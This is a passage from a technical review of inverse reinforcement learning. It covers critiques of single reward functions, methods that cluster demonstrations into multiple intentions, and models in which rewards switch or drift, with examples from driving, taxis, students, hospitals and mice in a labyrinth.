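### Jara-Ettinger's critique

The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger raised different objections in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019), which treats these methods as a model of theory of mind, the human ability to work out what other people think and want. He reports that Bayesian versions make human-like judgements about goals, beliefs and desires in simple two-dimensional displays. But he argues that a function assigning a number to each state of the world leaves out much of what people understand about each other's desires.

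One of his complaints is that the numbers don't show where the rewards come from. Someone who goes to a café may want the coffee, the company of friends or both. Suppose an analyst infers that the visit is worth 3 to her. That could be 2 for the coffee and 1 for the company, or the reverse. Both splits give the same predictions when her friends are there, but different ones when they stay at home.

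This complaint is fair for any reward function that only assigns a number to each state, however well it predicts behaviour. It applies less to a weighted sum with separate features for coffee and company, because the weights show how much each contributes. The recordings still have to include some visits with only one of the two, because if the friends are always at the café, the data determine only their combined contribution.

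Jara-Ettinger considers it a bigger problem that reward functions don't capture the logical and temporal structure of desires. He gives four kinds of example, but none of them rules out every possible single reward function.

Some desires depend on context, as when someone finds coffee more appealing in the morning. One reward function can express this if the state includes the time of day. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of them must combine the drink with the time, such as "coffee in the morning". A separate feature for the time would add the same amount to coffee as to tea at eight o'clock, so it couldn't affect the choice between them.

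Other desires depend on whether an earlier one has been satisfied. If someone enjoys coffee only after eating, the state has to include whether she has eaten. If it doesn't, and she has eaten on half of the recorded occasions, the observer sees her accept coffee half the time in what looks like the same state. The fitted reward function then represents her as indifferent to coffee, although she never is.

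A desire can also be for two things together. Jara-Ettinger's example is someone who likes coffee with sugar but neither on its own. If coffee is worth a, sugar b and having neither 0, then a and b can't be positive because she likes neither alone, but a + b must be positive because she likes them together. No weights satisfy both conditions. This problem may not show up in the data. If she could always have both and always took both, the computer would give coffee and sugar large positive weights and predict every recorded choice correctly. It would then wrongly predict that she drinks her coffee black when the sugar runs out.

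Finally, someone may like either of two things but not the combination, such as coffee and milk. Suppose she takes coffee half the time and milk the other half, never both or neither. Each feature is present in half of her choices, so feature matching gives both a weight of 0. The model then gives each of the four possibilities a probability of ¼ and, as in the corridor, fails to represent her strong preference.

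In these last two examples, adding a feature that marks the presence of both ingredients solves the problem. A reward function can give −1 to coffee alone, −1 to sugar alone and +1 to the two together. The weighted sum fails in these examples because none of its features marks the combination.

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case of this kind on a grid with coloured objects. The true reward was +1 near both of two particular colours, −1 near only the first and 0 elsewhere. Each model they compared had only one reward function. In one, the reward was a weighted sum of features. In the others, it depended on the distance, in a curved space, between a state's features and a learned point, so the effect of one feature depended on the others. On a 32 by 32 grid with 50 objects, the curved versions led to better policies than the weighted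 sum, including on new grids with the objects in different places.

Rusu and colleagues also applied their method to 26 recorded visits to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. The best curved version predicted the visitors' paths more accurately than a neural network, with 15 parameters instead of 1,601, but the final test used only four visits. The fitted model also suggested that the value of being near one exhibit depended on the distance to others, but the curved formula makes features interact regardless of the data.

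Fitting one reward function to all the visitors causes another problem. If some visitors seek out both of two exhibits and others seek out neither, this difference between visitors can be mistaken for a desire in each visitor to see the two together. Rusu and colleagues checked their result against a measure of whether visitors who came close to one exhibit also tended to come close to the other, but two groups with different tastes would produce that correlation too.

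Jara-Ettinger's examples are easier to deal with than the two junctions because an observer can in principle record the time, the meal and the sugar. But the analyst can add the right features only by already knowing how the desires fit together, which is much of what Jara-Ettinger thinks theory of mind should infer. He suggests representing desires as propositions built from simpler parts and deriving a reward function from them in each context.

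### How much a single reward loses in practice

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compares the two assumptions on records of real people. The single-reward method, energy-based distribution matching, learns one policy from a fixed set of demonstrations. The other method sorts the demonstrations into clusters and learns a policy for each with the same technique.

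Some of the data came from undergraduates learning probability from a computer tutor. They could solve each problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked solution. Islam measured how well each method predicted the choices of 53 students whose test results had improved or stayed high. The other data were hospital records from three sources, on treatment to prevent septic shock.

The table gives two standard scores, F1 and AUC, and a perfect score on either is 1. F1 falls when a method predicts a choice that people didn't make or misses one that they did. AUC measures how well the predicted probabilities separate the choices people made from the ones they didn't, and random guessing scores 0.5.

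| Data | F1, one policy | F1, several | AUC, one policy | AUC, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, five-fold cross-validation | 0.705 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| Students, predicting a later year's class | 0.656 | 0.740 | 0.789 | 0.871 |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 0.634 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.779 |
| Hospital records, CCHS | 0.631 | 0.607 | 0.553 | 0.605 |
| Hospital records, Mayo Clinic | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.597 |

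Using several policies instead of one worked clearly better for MIMIC-III and for the students (results first reported in 2024). Results for the other two hospitals were mixed, which Islam suggests is because their data sets are about a tenth the size of MIMIC-III. This is plausible, since sorting a small data set into clusters leaves few demonstrations for each policy, but three hospital data sets are too few to confirm it.

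The gains also don't prove that the students wanted different things. Both methods produce policies rather than explicit reward functions, and people can behave differently because of habit or skill. The clusters found in the cross-validation test didn't differ significantly in test scores or training time, which is slight evidence against skill as the cause, although Islam had selected only successful students. Islam also sorted students in the later class into clusters learned from the earlier class, using a formula that depends on each student's own actions. If those actions included the choices to be predicted, the method with several policies had an unfair advantage.

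Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) warn in *HAD-Gen* that inverse reinforcement learning tends to learn an average driving policy. They sorted 10,080 vehicles on a motorway into normal, cautious and aggressive groups and fitted a reward function to each group. The fitted rewards favoured a smaller time gap to the vehicle in front for normal drivers (weight −0.52) and a larger one for cautious drivers (+0.17). This difference is partly built in, because they used that gap to form the groups. They also didn't fit a single reward function for comparison.

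The aggressive group contained only seven vehicles, so its weights are unreliable. But those seven would make up less than 0.1% of any average over all the drivers, so an engineer could learn almost nothing about them from a single reward function, even though reckless drivers are among the most important to simulate when testing a self-driving car.

Simulations are useful because the researchers know the true desires. Shah and colleagues simulated two kinds of traveller on a small grid, one who prefers to walk on grass and one who prefers rocks, neither of whom can enter water. They mixed the two kinds of path without labels and fitted either one reward function or two, repeating the test with 50 sets of demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per path was −203.732 with one reward function and −203.699 with two. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but the second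 reward function made a typical path only about 3% more probable, compared with a doubling for each drive in the two-junction example.

The method also has to infer which squares are forbidden, and one reward function did nearly as well at this as two, with an F1 score of 0.891 compared with 0.907. This makes sense because both kinds of traveller stay out of the water, so averaging over them doesn't cancel out that shared behaviour.

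A single reward function can lose only a little likelihood and still be badly wrong about desires. With two reward functions, the method correctly found one traveller who likes grass and dislikes rocks and another with the opposite tastes. A single reward function has only one weight for grass and one for rocks, so it can't describe both travellers. Shah and colleagues have to choose the number of reward functions in advance, and they warn that choosing too many may split one kind of behaviour into redundant groups.

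## One reward function for each demonstration

If an analyst knows which of the two-junction drivers always turn left, he can divide the recordings into two sets and fit a reward function to each. But the recordings usually aren't labelled. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had surveillance in mind, where the aim is to tell threatening behaviour from normal behaviour without being told people's intentions.

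Their model assumes that N demonstrations follow at most K reward functions, which they call intentions, with K smaller than N. Each demonstration follows one intention from beginning to end, whereas the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns an intention to each step. The analyst chooses K and must infer the weights θⱼ of each reward function, the share ρⱼ of demonstrations that follow it, and which demonstrations those are.

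### Sorting and fitting in turns

The analyst needs the reward functions to sort the demonstrations, but needs the sorted demonstrations to fit the reward functions. Expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method for data with missing labels, handles this circularity by starting from random guesses and alternating between the two tasks.

The expectation step takes the current reward functions as given and calculates the probability zᵢⱼ that demonstration i belongs to intention j:

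zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ × Π πⱼ(a | s) / Z

The product runs over the steps of the demonstration, πⱼ is the Boltzmann policy for reward function j, and Z makes the probabilities for each demonstration add up to 1. The transition probabilities are the same under every intention, so they cancel.

Suppose a left turn has a probability of 0.9 under reward function A and 0.1 under B. A drive with two left turns then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under A and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under B. If A and B are equally common among drivers, the probability that this driver follows A is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If only one driver in ten follows A, it is 0.081/0.090 = 0.9. A drive with one left and one right turn has a probability of 0.09 under both, so the analyst learns nothing from it about which reward function the driver follows.

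The maximisation step takes these probabilities as given and refits everything else. With known labels, the log-likelihood would be a sum of log ρⱼ + log Pr(ξᵢ | θⱼ) over the demonstrations ξᵢ, with j the right intention for each. Since the labels are unknown, the computer maximises the average of this sum over the possible labels:

Σ (over demonstrations i) Σ (over intentions j) zᵢⱼ × [log ρⱼ + log Pr(ξᵢ | θⱼ)]

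The shares and the reward weights appear in separate terms, so the computer can optimise them separately. The best ρⱼ is the average of zᵢⱼ over all the demonstrations. The best θⱼ maximises the log-likelihood of the standard recipe, with each demonstration weighted by zᵢⱼ. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can therefore find the reward weights, running once for each intention.

If half the drives are left-left and half are right-right, the weighted data for A are now 99% left turns. Refitting raises the probability of a left turn under A from 0.9 to about 0.99, and the next expectation step assigns the left-left drives to A with probability 0.9998. After a few rounds, the two groups are almost completely separate.

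Vroman notes that each round is guaranteed to increase the likelihood, but that the method often stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the starting point. If A and B began with identical weights, every drive would be assigned half to each, both reward functions would be refitted to the same data, and they would stay identical.

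### Puddles and bad drivers

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a puddle grid like their earlier one. One simulated demonstrator always avoided the puddles on her way to the goal and supplied five demonstrations. Another ignored the puddles and supplied seven. The researchers set K to 5, more than necessary, and ran the method for ten rounds.

The method sorted all twelve demonstrations sensibly. It gave one path by the puddle-ignoring demonstrator a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider, which is reasonable because the path was ambiguous. The five clusters contained only two different policies, and the other three were copies. Setting K too high did no harm here, but the researchers had to compare the clusters by hand to find the duplicates.

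Their harder test used a simulated three-lane highway on which a car can stay in its lane or move left or right. The features were speed, collisions and driving off the road. A human subject imitated four styles of driving:

| Style | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind |
| Demolition | Hits every car | Avoids it |
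| Nasty | Hits every car | Doesn't mind |

The learner then saw a new demonstration in the Student style and had to drive well by the Student's standards. It did better when it used the clusters than when it learned from the new demonstration alone or pooled all the recordings into one set.

Vroman repeated the test in her thesis with three 60-step demonstrations of each style and K set to 5. She measured value loss, or how much less reward the learner's policy gets than the best policy under the demonstrator's true reward function. The loss was 0.32 for clustering with maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning and 1.45 for a single reward function fitted to all the demonstrations.

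The improvement also depends on the learning method used inside the clustering procedure. Vroman tried six others. A maximum-entropy method had a loss of 0.44, but the other five had losses between 1.37 and 1.78, so most did no better than the single reward function. The two successful methods are the ones that maximise likelihood, as the maximisation step requires. The test is small, with one person acting out all four styles and only the Student style used for evaluation.

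### Letting the data set the number of intentions

An analyst rarely knows K. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the need to choose it by using a Dirichlet process, a prior distribution that allows any number of groups. Its effect is easiest to see when one demonstration is added to others that already have groups. If M demonstrations are already sorted, the prior probabilities are

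- nₖ / (M + α) for joining group k, which has nₖ members
- α / (M + α) for starting a new group

α is called the concentration parameter. If α = 1 and twelve demonstrations are already sorted into groups of eight and four, the next demonstration joins the larger group with probability 8/13, joins the smaller one with probability 4/13, and starts a new one with probability 1/13. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant where customers prefer crowded tables but occasionally sit at an empty one.

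Choi and Kim use random sampling to combine this prior with the observed behaviour. For each demonstration, the algorithm proposes a group according to the rule above. If the group is new, the algorithm draws its reward function at random from the prior. It accepts the move if the proposed reward function makes the demonstration more probable than the current one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the proposed likelihood to the current one. It then adjusts each group's reward function, mostly towards a better fit but with some random noise. Over many rounds, this produces a sample of plausible groupings and reward functions instead of a single best guess.

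They tested the method on another simulated highway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. They then gave each method a new demonstration by one of the same three drivers. The table shows averages over ten data sets.

| Method | Value loss | Value loss for a new demonstration | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward function for every demonstration | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
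| Expectation-maximisation, K = 3 | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| Expectation-maximisation, K = 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

Expectation-maximisation did much worse with the correct number of intentions than with twice as many. Choi and Kim attribute its poor results to local optima. With only three clusters, if two fit the same driver, the third has to fit the other two, which is less likely to happen when there are spare clusters.

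Fitting every demonstration separately beat expectation-maximisation. Clustering helps by pooling data from people who want the same thing, but a wrong cluster pools data from people who want different things, which can be worse than not pooling at all. Choi and Kim varied the amount of data in a grid experiment. Neither clustering method was much better than separate fitting with few demonstrations per reward function, but both were better with more.

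They then recorded four styles of play in the video game *Mario Bros*, with three demonstrations each. The Dirichlet process produced five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with those of the expert, who collects coins and kills enemies. It also split the enemy killer's games into two groups. The fitted rewards mostly made sense. For example, the coin collector's group had a weight of 1.00 for coins and −0.81 for killing enemies. Expectation-maximisation with K = 4 mixed up the players more, even after 100 restarts.

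The number of groups still depends partly on the analyst, who chooses α. Before the computer processes any behaviour, the expected number of groups among twelve demonstrations is about 3.1 when α is 1 and about 6.5 when α is 5. Enough data can override this expectation, but a dozen demonstrations may not.

### Neural rewards and better starting points

Choi and Kim's rewards are still weighted sums of features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The intentions share five layers that turn the original features into more useful ones, and each intention has its own weighted sum of these new features. When the Chinese restaurant process puts a demonstration in a new group, the algorithm adds a weighted sum for that group. It deletes the weighted sum of any group that loses all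 its demonstrations.

One of their test environments is a 32 by 32 grid in which each square holds an object of one of two colours. The features are the colours of the current square and the eight around it. A demonstrator might receive a reward of 5 when four neighbouring squares have the first colour, −10 when five do, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this reward function.

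Their method had a lower value loss than Choi and Kim's method and expectation-maximisation, especially on grids like this one, and it kept its advantage when they applied the learned reward functions to new random grids. Much of that advantage may come from the neural network, since the older methods could not represent the true rewards. They tested the grouping better by comparing their method with versions of it that fixed the number of intentions at two or five. As the true number went from one to six, the fixed versions did worse when their number was wrong, while the adaptive method was less sensitive. The best values of α were between 0.5 and 1. Smaller values produced too few groups and larger ones too many, and both increased the value loss.

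*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) keeps the number of reward functions, K, fixed and addresses the local optima of expectation-maximisation. It adds up the features along each demonstration, groups the demonstrations by these totals with a standard clustering algorithm, and fits a reward function to each group. Expectation-maximisation then starts from these reward functions instead of from random weights.

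Sorting demonstrations by their feature totals makes sense under the maximum-entropy model. If two demonstrations have the same totals, every weighted-sum reward function gives them the same return, so expectation-maximisation would give them the same membership probabilities. Snoswell and colleagues also proved that the starting point is close to a stable solution if most demonstrations of each intention have totals clearly separate from those of other intentions.

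They tested this on random grids with lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each simulated traveller preferred one material. The table gives averages over 100 grids with 100 demonstrations each, and lower values are better throughout.

| Starting point | Rounds needed | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.22 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
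| Clustered by feature totals | 3.41 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels supplied | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The reward error is the average value loss when the learned reward functions are matched to the true ones in the best possible way. Starting from clusters worked about as well as knowing the true labels. The random start had almost the same likelihood but nearly twice the reward error, so an analyst who compares only likelihoods could easily keep a bad set of reward functions.

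Snoswell and colleagues also fitted three intentions to taxi journeys in Porto, on a road network with 292,604 segments. The better starting point reduced the training time from 198 minutes to 68, with similar likelihoods. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits. The experiment shows that the method is practical for a whole city, but not that it identified what the drivers wanted, because their true intentions are unknown.

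### When the groups are not desires

Mone and colleagues sort the demonstrations before fitting any reward functions. They train a neural network to place similar demonstrations close together, group nearby demonstrations without choosing the number of groups, K, in advance, and then fit a reward function to each group. They compared this method with Ess-InfoGAIL, which requires a fixed K and a few labelled demonstrations, on five simulated robots. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true groups, their method scored 1.00 for a robot that pushes objects. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.90 when K was correct, 0.74 when K was half the true number and 0.62 when K was double.

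For a robot arm, however, the method found twelve groups where the researchers had built in six intentions, because the arm could carry out each intention with its elbow up or down. This mismatch raises a problem, though Mone and colleagues count it as an advantage because the method finds what is actually in the data and lets an engineer choose the elbow position.

This is useful for controlling a robot but misleading as an account of what the demonstrator wanted. The true reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to its target, but each reward function fitted to an elbow-up group also penalised elbow-down movements. On a scale from 0 (equivalent reward functions) to 1 (the maximum distance), these reward functions were 0.71 from the true one. The ones from Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6 were closer, at 0.62. Combining the twelve by taking the highest reward any of them gave reduced the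 distance to 0.54. A method can therefore sort behaviour very well and still represent different ways of doing something as different desires.

The same doubt applies to the student data that Islam clustered by expectation-maximisation, using policies instead of reward functions. He increased the number of clusters until one was empty or the likelihood hardly changed. This divided the 53 students into four clusters of 25, 13, 11 and 4.

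In the test across school years, the method grouped 24 students into five clusters, two of which had only two members. The next year's 29 students were spread over the same five clusters in proportions that didn't differ significantly from the first year's. This suggests that the clusters describe something stable, although a test with so few students would detect only large differences. Clustering policies also leaves the analyst without reward functions from which to work out what each group would choose if the tutor offered a new kind of exercise or a hospital offered a new treatment.

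### Acting before the intention is clear

Once the clusters exist, a machine may have to help someone after seeing only a little of her behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the probability pⱼ that her demonstration belongs to each intention j, as in the expectation step. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then look for the policy with the highest expected return when any of the intentions might be right.

Write f(s, a) for the discounted amount of time a policy spends taking action a in state s. Under reward function rⱼ, the policy's return is Σ f(s, a) × rⱼ(s, a). Averaging over the intentions gives

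Σⱼ pⱼ Σ f(s, a) × rⱼ(s, a) = Σ f(s, a) × [Σⱼ pⱼ × rⱼ(s, a)]

The expression in square brackets is a single reward function, the average of the separate ones weighted by their probabilities. The best policy maximises this average, so the machine recombines the reward functions it had separated.

This is often right. Suppose a driverless taxi can stop at the station, at the museum or halfway between them. The passenger is equally likely to be a traveller or a sightseer.

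| | Station | Halfway | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a traveller | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Value to a sightseer | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Average at even odds | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The taxi should stop halfway. Neither passenger would choose this stop for herself, but it is the best choice for a taxi that can't tell them apart. If the odds were nine to one in favour of the traveller, the averages would be 9, 7 and 1, and the taxi should go to the station.

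The averaging assumes that the taxi will learn nothing more before it acts. In the equation, f is the same for every intention, so the taxi behaves the same way whoever the passenger is. Suppose the taxi can ask her where she is going, for a penalty of 1. If it asks, it will always take her to the right place, for a return of 9 instead of 7. A planner that uses only the averaged reward and the taxi's position would never ask, because asking incurs the penalty and leaves the position unchanged. To account for the benefit of asking, the planner needs a state that also includes the current probabilities, which an answer can change. The reward at each moment is still an average, but it changes as the taxi learns.

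Averaging also requires the reward functions to have comparable scales. If travellers chose three times as reliably as sightseers (a β three times as large), a method that fixes β would infer values of 30, 21 and 0 for the travellers. The averages at even odds would become 15, 14 and 5, and the taxi would go to the station only because travellers choose more reliably. Potential shaping does not cause this problem as long as the transitions stay the same, because the average of several shaped reward functions is a shaped version of their average.

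A high average can also hide a bad outcome for one of the possible passengers. At odds of nine to one, going to the station gives the sightseer nothing, while stopping halfway guarantees 7 to everyone. Someone who cares most about the worst case would stop halfway, but the averaged reward doesn't represent that concern.

The averaged reward is suitable for deciding what the machine should do, but not for predicting what the demonstrator will do. For the two-junction drivers, it would again predict a random turn, with even odds, at each junction. For prediction, the analyst should keep the policies separate and weight their predictions, which gives left-left half the time and right-right the other half.

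### A library of known intentions

The clusters form a library of reward functions, with a record of how common each one is. This is useful for transfer, which means using what was learned in one task or environment in another. A new driver's first few turns may be enough to identify her group, and the machine can then use what it has learned from that group. It can also plan with the same reward functions on a new map, as Bighashdel and colleagues did, if the features mean the same thing there and the reward functions don't just describe the old behaviour.

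A fixed library has no reward function for someone who wants something new. The membership probabilities must add up to 1, so Bayes' rule will still divide her among the known intentions, however badly they all fit. Suppose a driver always turns left at the first junction and right at the second. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each of her drives is equally likely under A and B, so even a hundred drives would leave the odds at fifty-fifty. The only sign of the poor fit is that each drive has a probability of just 0.09 under either reward function, which the analyst will miss unless he checks the likelihoods themselves.

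Choi and Kim partly solve this problem. In their method, after M earlier demonstrations, a new one has a prior probability of α/(α + M) of following a reward function outside the library. With α = 1 and twelve earlier demonstrations, that is about 8%. If the known reward functions fit the demonstration badly enough, the method assigns it a new one. But it has to estimate the new function from that demonstration and the general prior, without using the intentions it has already learned. Their highway test used only familiar drivers, so it doesn't show how well this works. The method of Mone and colleagues can also flag an unfamiliar group, but then has to train a new reward function for it. In 2011, Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf had proposed fitting a separate reward function to every demonstration, with all of them sharing a learned prior.

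Suppose the library contains Safe, Student and Demolition but not Nasty. The weights for collisions and for leaving the road are (−1, −1) for Safe, (−1, 0) for Student and (1, −1) for Demolition. Nasty would be (1, 0). No average of the three gives this, because only Demolition has a collision weight of 1, and its weight for leaving the road is −1. Student plus Demolition minus Safe gives (1, 0), but subtracting Safe would require a negative probability, which Bayes' rule never assigns. Demolition includes Nasty's liking for collisions and Student includes its indifference to leaving the road, but the library stores each style as a whole and cannot separate these attitudes to combine them.

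## Reward functions that switch during a demonstration

If a library has one reward function for left-turners and one for right-turners, neither fits a driver who always turns left at the first junction and right at the second. If she can switch from the left-turning function to the right-turning one between the junctions, the probability of her drive is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.09 under either function alone.

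In 2000, Ng and Russell left open the question of whether, when no single reward function makes sense of someone's behaviour, one can find "locally consistent" reward functions that each explain the behaviour in some region of the state space. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) presents a method for finding them. Its motivating example is a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

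As with the thirsty mouse, a single reward function could explain this driver's behavior if it included the cost of tolls and the state included the current toll. Switching models are useful when the observer doesn't know the cause of a change or can't record it.

### A hidden reward function for every step

In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, the demonstrator has a finite set of reward functions, and one of them, her current intention, guides each action. When she reaches a state s with intention z, her next intention is z′ with probability τ(z′ | z, s), where z′ = z if she keeps the same intention. She then chooses an action from the Boltzmann policy for z′. The observer sees her states and actions but not her intentions.

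If he has no idea what triggers the switches, the computer estimates a separate set of switching probabilities for every state in the recordings. If he has recorded possible triggers, such as tolls or traffic speed, it can fit a formula that also applies to states nobody visited. With two intentions, the formula is

P(keep the current intention) = exp(ω · x) / (1 + exp(ω · x))

where x lists the triggers in the current state and ω their weights. In one simulated grid, a traveller heads for a destination but may turn back at a barrier. For her, ω · x is 1 at a barrier and 12 everywhere else. She therefore carries on with a probability of 0.731 at a barrier, and almost never changes her mind elsewhere.

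The algorithm again uses expectation-maximisation, but with a missing label for each step rather than each demonstration. It calculates the probability of each intention at a given step by going forwards through the demonstration to measure how well each intention fits the actions so far, then backwards to do the same for the later actions. It then refits each reward function, weighting every step by these probabilities, and re-estimates how often the demonstrator switches.

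Once the fitting is complete, the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for hidden sequences, finds the likeliest sequence of intentions. Suppose a driver's intention has a 0.1 probability of switching between one junction and the next. If she turns left, right and left, there are two main explanations. She may have wanted to go left throughout and made one mistake, which has a probability of (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) × 0.9² = 0.066. Or she may have switched to the right-turning intention and back again, which has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007. The algorithm chooses the mistake. If she turns left twice and then right twice, one switch is nine times as likely as two mistakes. (All of these figures leave out the probability of her first intention, which is the same in each case.)

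Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with the clustering of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, the special case where the probability of switching is zero. In two simulated grids where travellers switched, only the new method came close to the likelihood of the true model. When they removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier squares in the grid with barriers, the formula still predicted the switching probabilities there accurately.

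They also used the routes of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. They fitted two reward functions. One had a weight of −49 for distance from the destination, which they interpret as an intention to drive there directly. The other had a weight of only −9.2 for distance and large weights for two roads, which they interpret as an intention to take a detour. Drivers with the direct intention almost never switched, while those with the detour intention tended to keep it in slow traffic and drop it in fast traffic. Clustering produced two versions of the direct intention and no detour intention.

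The names of these intentions can be misleading. In Nguyen and colleagues' example trip, the model assigns the detour intention to the driver only on a slow slip road, then assigns the detour itself, along Depot Road, to the direct intention. The likelihood comparison favors the more flexible model, because it scores each method on all 59 trips, including those used for fitting.

### Why not add the intention to the state?

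One could try to get back to a single reward function by adding the current intention to the state. The reward would then depend on this extended state, and the switching probabilities would become part of the transitions.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why this isn't always possible. To plan with such a state, the driver would need to know how likely she is to switch reward functions in places she hasn't reached yet. That likelihood depends on things like tolls and traffic, which she observes only when she gets there and which may vary unpredictably. In their model, she therefore works out a separate policy for each reward function beforehand and switches between policies as she drives.

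This argument depends on what the demonstrator knows, so it doesn't apply to a commuter who knows exactly when the rush hour starts. But even for her, the two models predict different behaviour. She prepares for her own switches if she plans with the extended state, but not if she uses separate policies. Some other reward function on the extended state will reproduce the separate policies, but only by encoding the policies themselves.

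### Gradual drift

Much of the later work uses recordings that Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. For seven hours, two groups of ten mice could freely enter and leave a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One group was thirsty and could get water at the end of one passage, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had plenty to drink beforehand and had no water in the labyrinth.

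In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, proposed that the mice's rewards change smoothly. Their reward function at time t is a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives a fixed number to every node:

r_t(s) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

The maps u stay fixed while the weights α change over time, and the method penalises large jumps in α from one step to the next. With 127 nodes, 20 time steps and two maps, the method has to estimate 294 numbers. A separate reward for every node at every step would require 2,540.

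For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which the mice used as their home. The water map mattered most at the start of a journey, and the home map mattered more after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave a low reward to the entrance and a high one to a node just beyond it. It predicted the mice's choices on held-out journeys much better than two methods with a fixed reward function.

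However, the weights depend only on the time since the start and are the same for every journey, so Ashwood and colleagues had to select about 200 similar journeys for each group of mice. Sharing the weights can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose every mouse wants only water until it drinks and only home afterwards, and the mice reach the port at different times between the fifth and fifteenth steps. At the tenth step, about half of them have drunk. A single pair of weights has to fit both halves, so the fitted curves would cross slowly even though every mouse switched instantly.

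### Sudden switches

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that the demonstrator switches between distinct intentions. The probability of a switch depends only on the current intention, so the sequence of intentions is a Markov chain. If a mouse has a 10% chance of losing its thirst at each step, its thirst lasts ten steps on average, and a mouse that has just drunk is no more likely to lose its thirst than one that is still looking for water.

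Their method also differs in that it solves linear equations for the reward functions directly, without gradient ascent. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the difference between two action values equals the difference between the logarithms of the action probabilities. If a mouse turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, the left turn is worth log 4 = 1.39 more. Subtracting the discounted value of the place each turn leads to leaves the difference in immediate reward, which gives a linear equation. The equations leave one number undetermined in each state, the same freedom as in potential shaping, so the solver has to pick one of the solutions.

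This method predicted behaviour almost as well as the true model in a simulated grid where a traveller sometimes gave up after hitting a barrier. It outperformed dynamic inverse reinforcement learning both in that simulation and on both groups of mice. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that intentions change in steps rather than gradually.

The comparison doesn't isolate that question, though. In the simulated grid, their method already did better when both models had just one intention and nothing could switch or drift. Their method gives each action in each state its own reward, while the model of Ashwood and colleagues gives one reward to each state, so their method can fit a wider range of policies. A fair test would keep the reward functions and the solver the same and vary only how the intentions change over time.

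Zhu and colleagues also studied nine thirsty mice that had to choose between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water, and the working spout switched once a mouse was choosing correctly most of the time. When the model had three intentions, the researchers called them "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration". Under exploitation, mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. Mice chose correctly 86% of the time under exploitation, 64% when disengaged and 56% under exploration.

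These are probably not three desires. A mouse that picks at random after a mistake may want water as much as ever but be tired, distracted or unsure which spout is working. The model can represent a change in behavior only as a change in reward function, so it will treat a lapse of attention as a change in what the mouse wants.

### Switches that depend on place and recent history

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of memory to the Markov chain. Their method, SWIRL, shares its name with an unrelated robotics method from 2016–2018. As in the model of Nguyen and colleagues, the probability of switching depends on both the animal's location and its current intention. The reward can also depend on where the animal was one or more steps earlier.

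The earlier location matters at the water port because a mouse that has just arrived gets a drink, while a mouse that stays there gets nothing more for 90 seconds. If the reward depends only on the current location, arriving and staying are worth the same. Ke and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where an animal alternated between water and home and got water once per visit. Only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the true reward functions accurately.

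For the real labyrinth, they used the recordings of the thirsty mice as 238 sequences of 500 steps, much longer and more varied than the selected journeys in the earlier studies. With three intentions, which they named water, home and explore, the version with both kinds of memory predicted held-out sequences better than versions with only one kind or neither. In the explore intention, a mouse at the water port got a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse from elsewhere got 0.7 for arriving. (These are on a scale from 0 to 1.)

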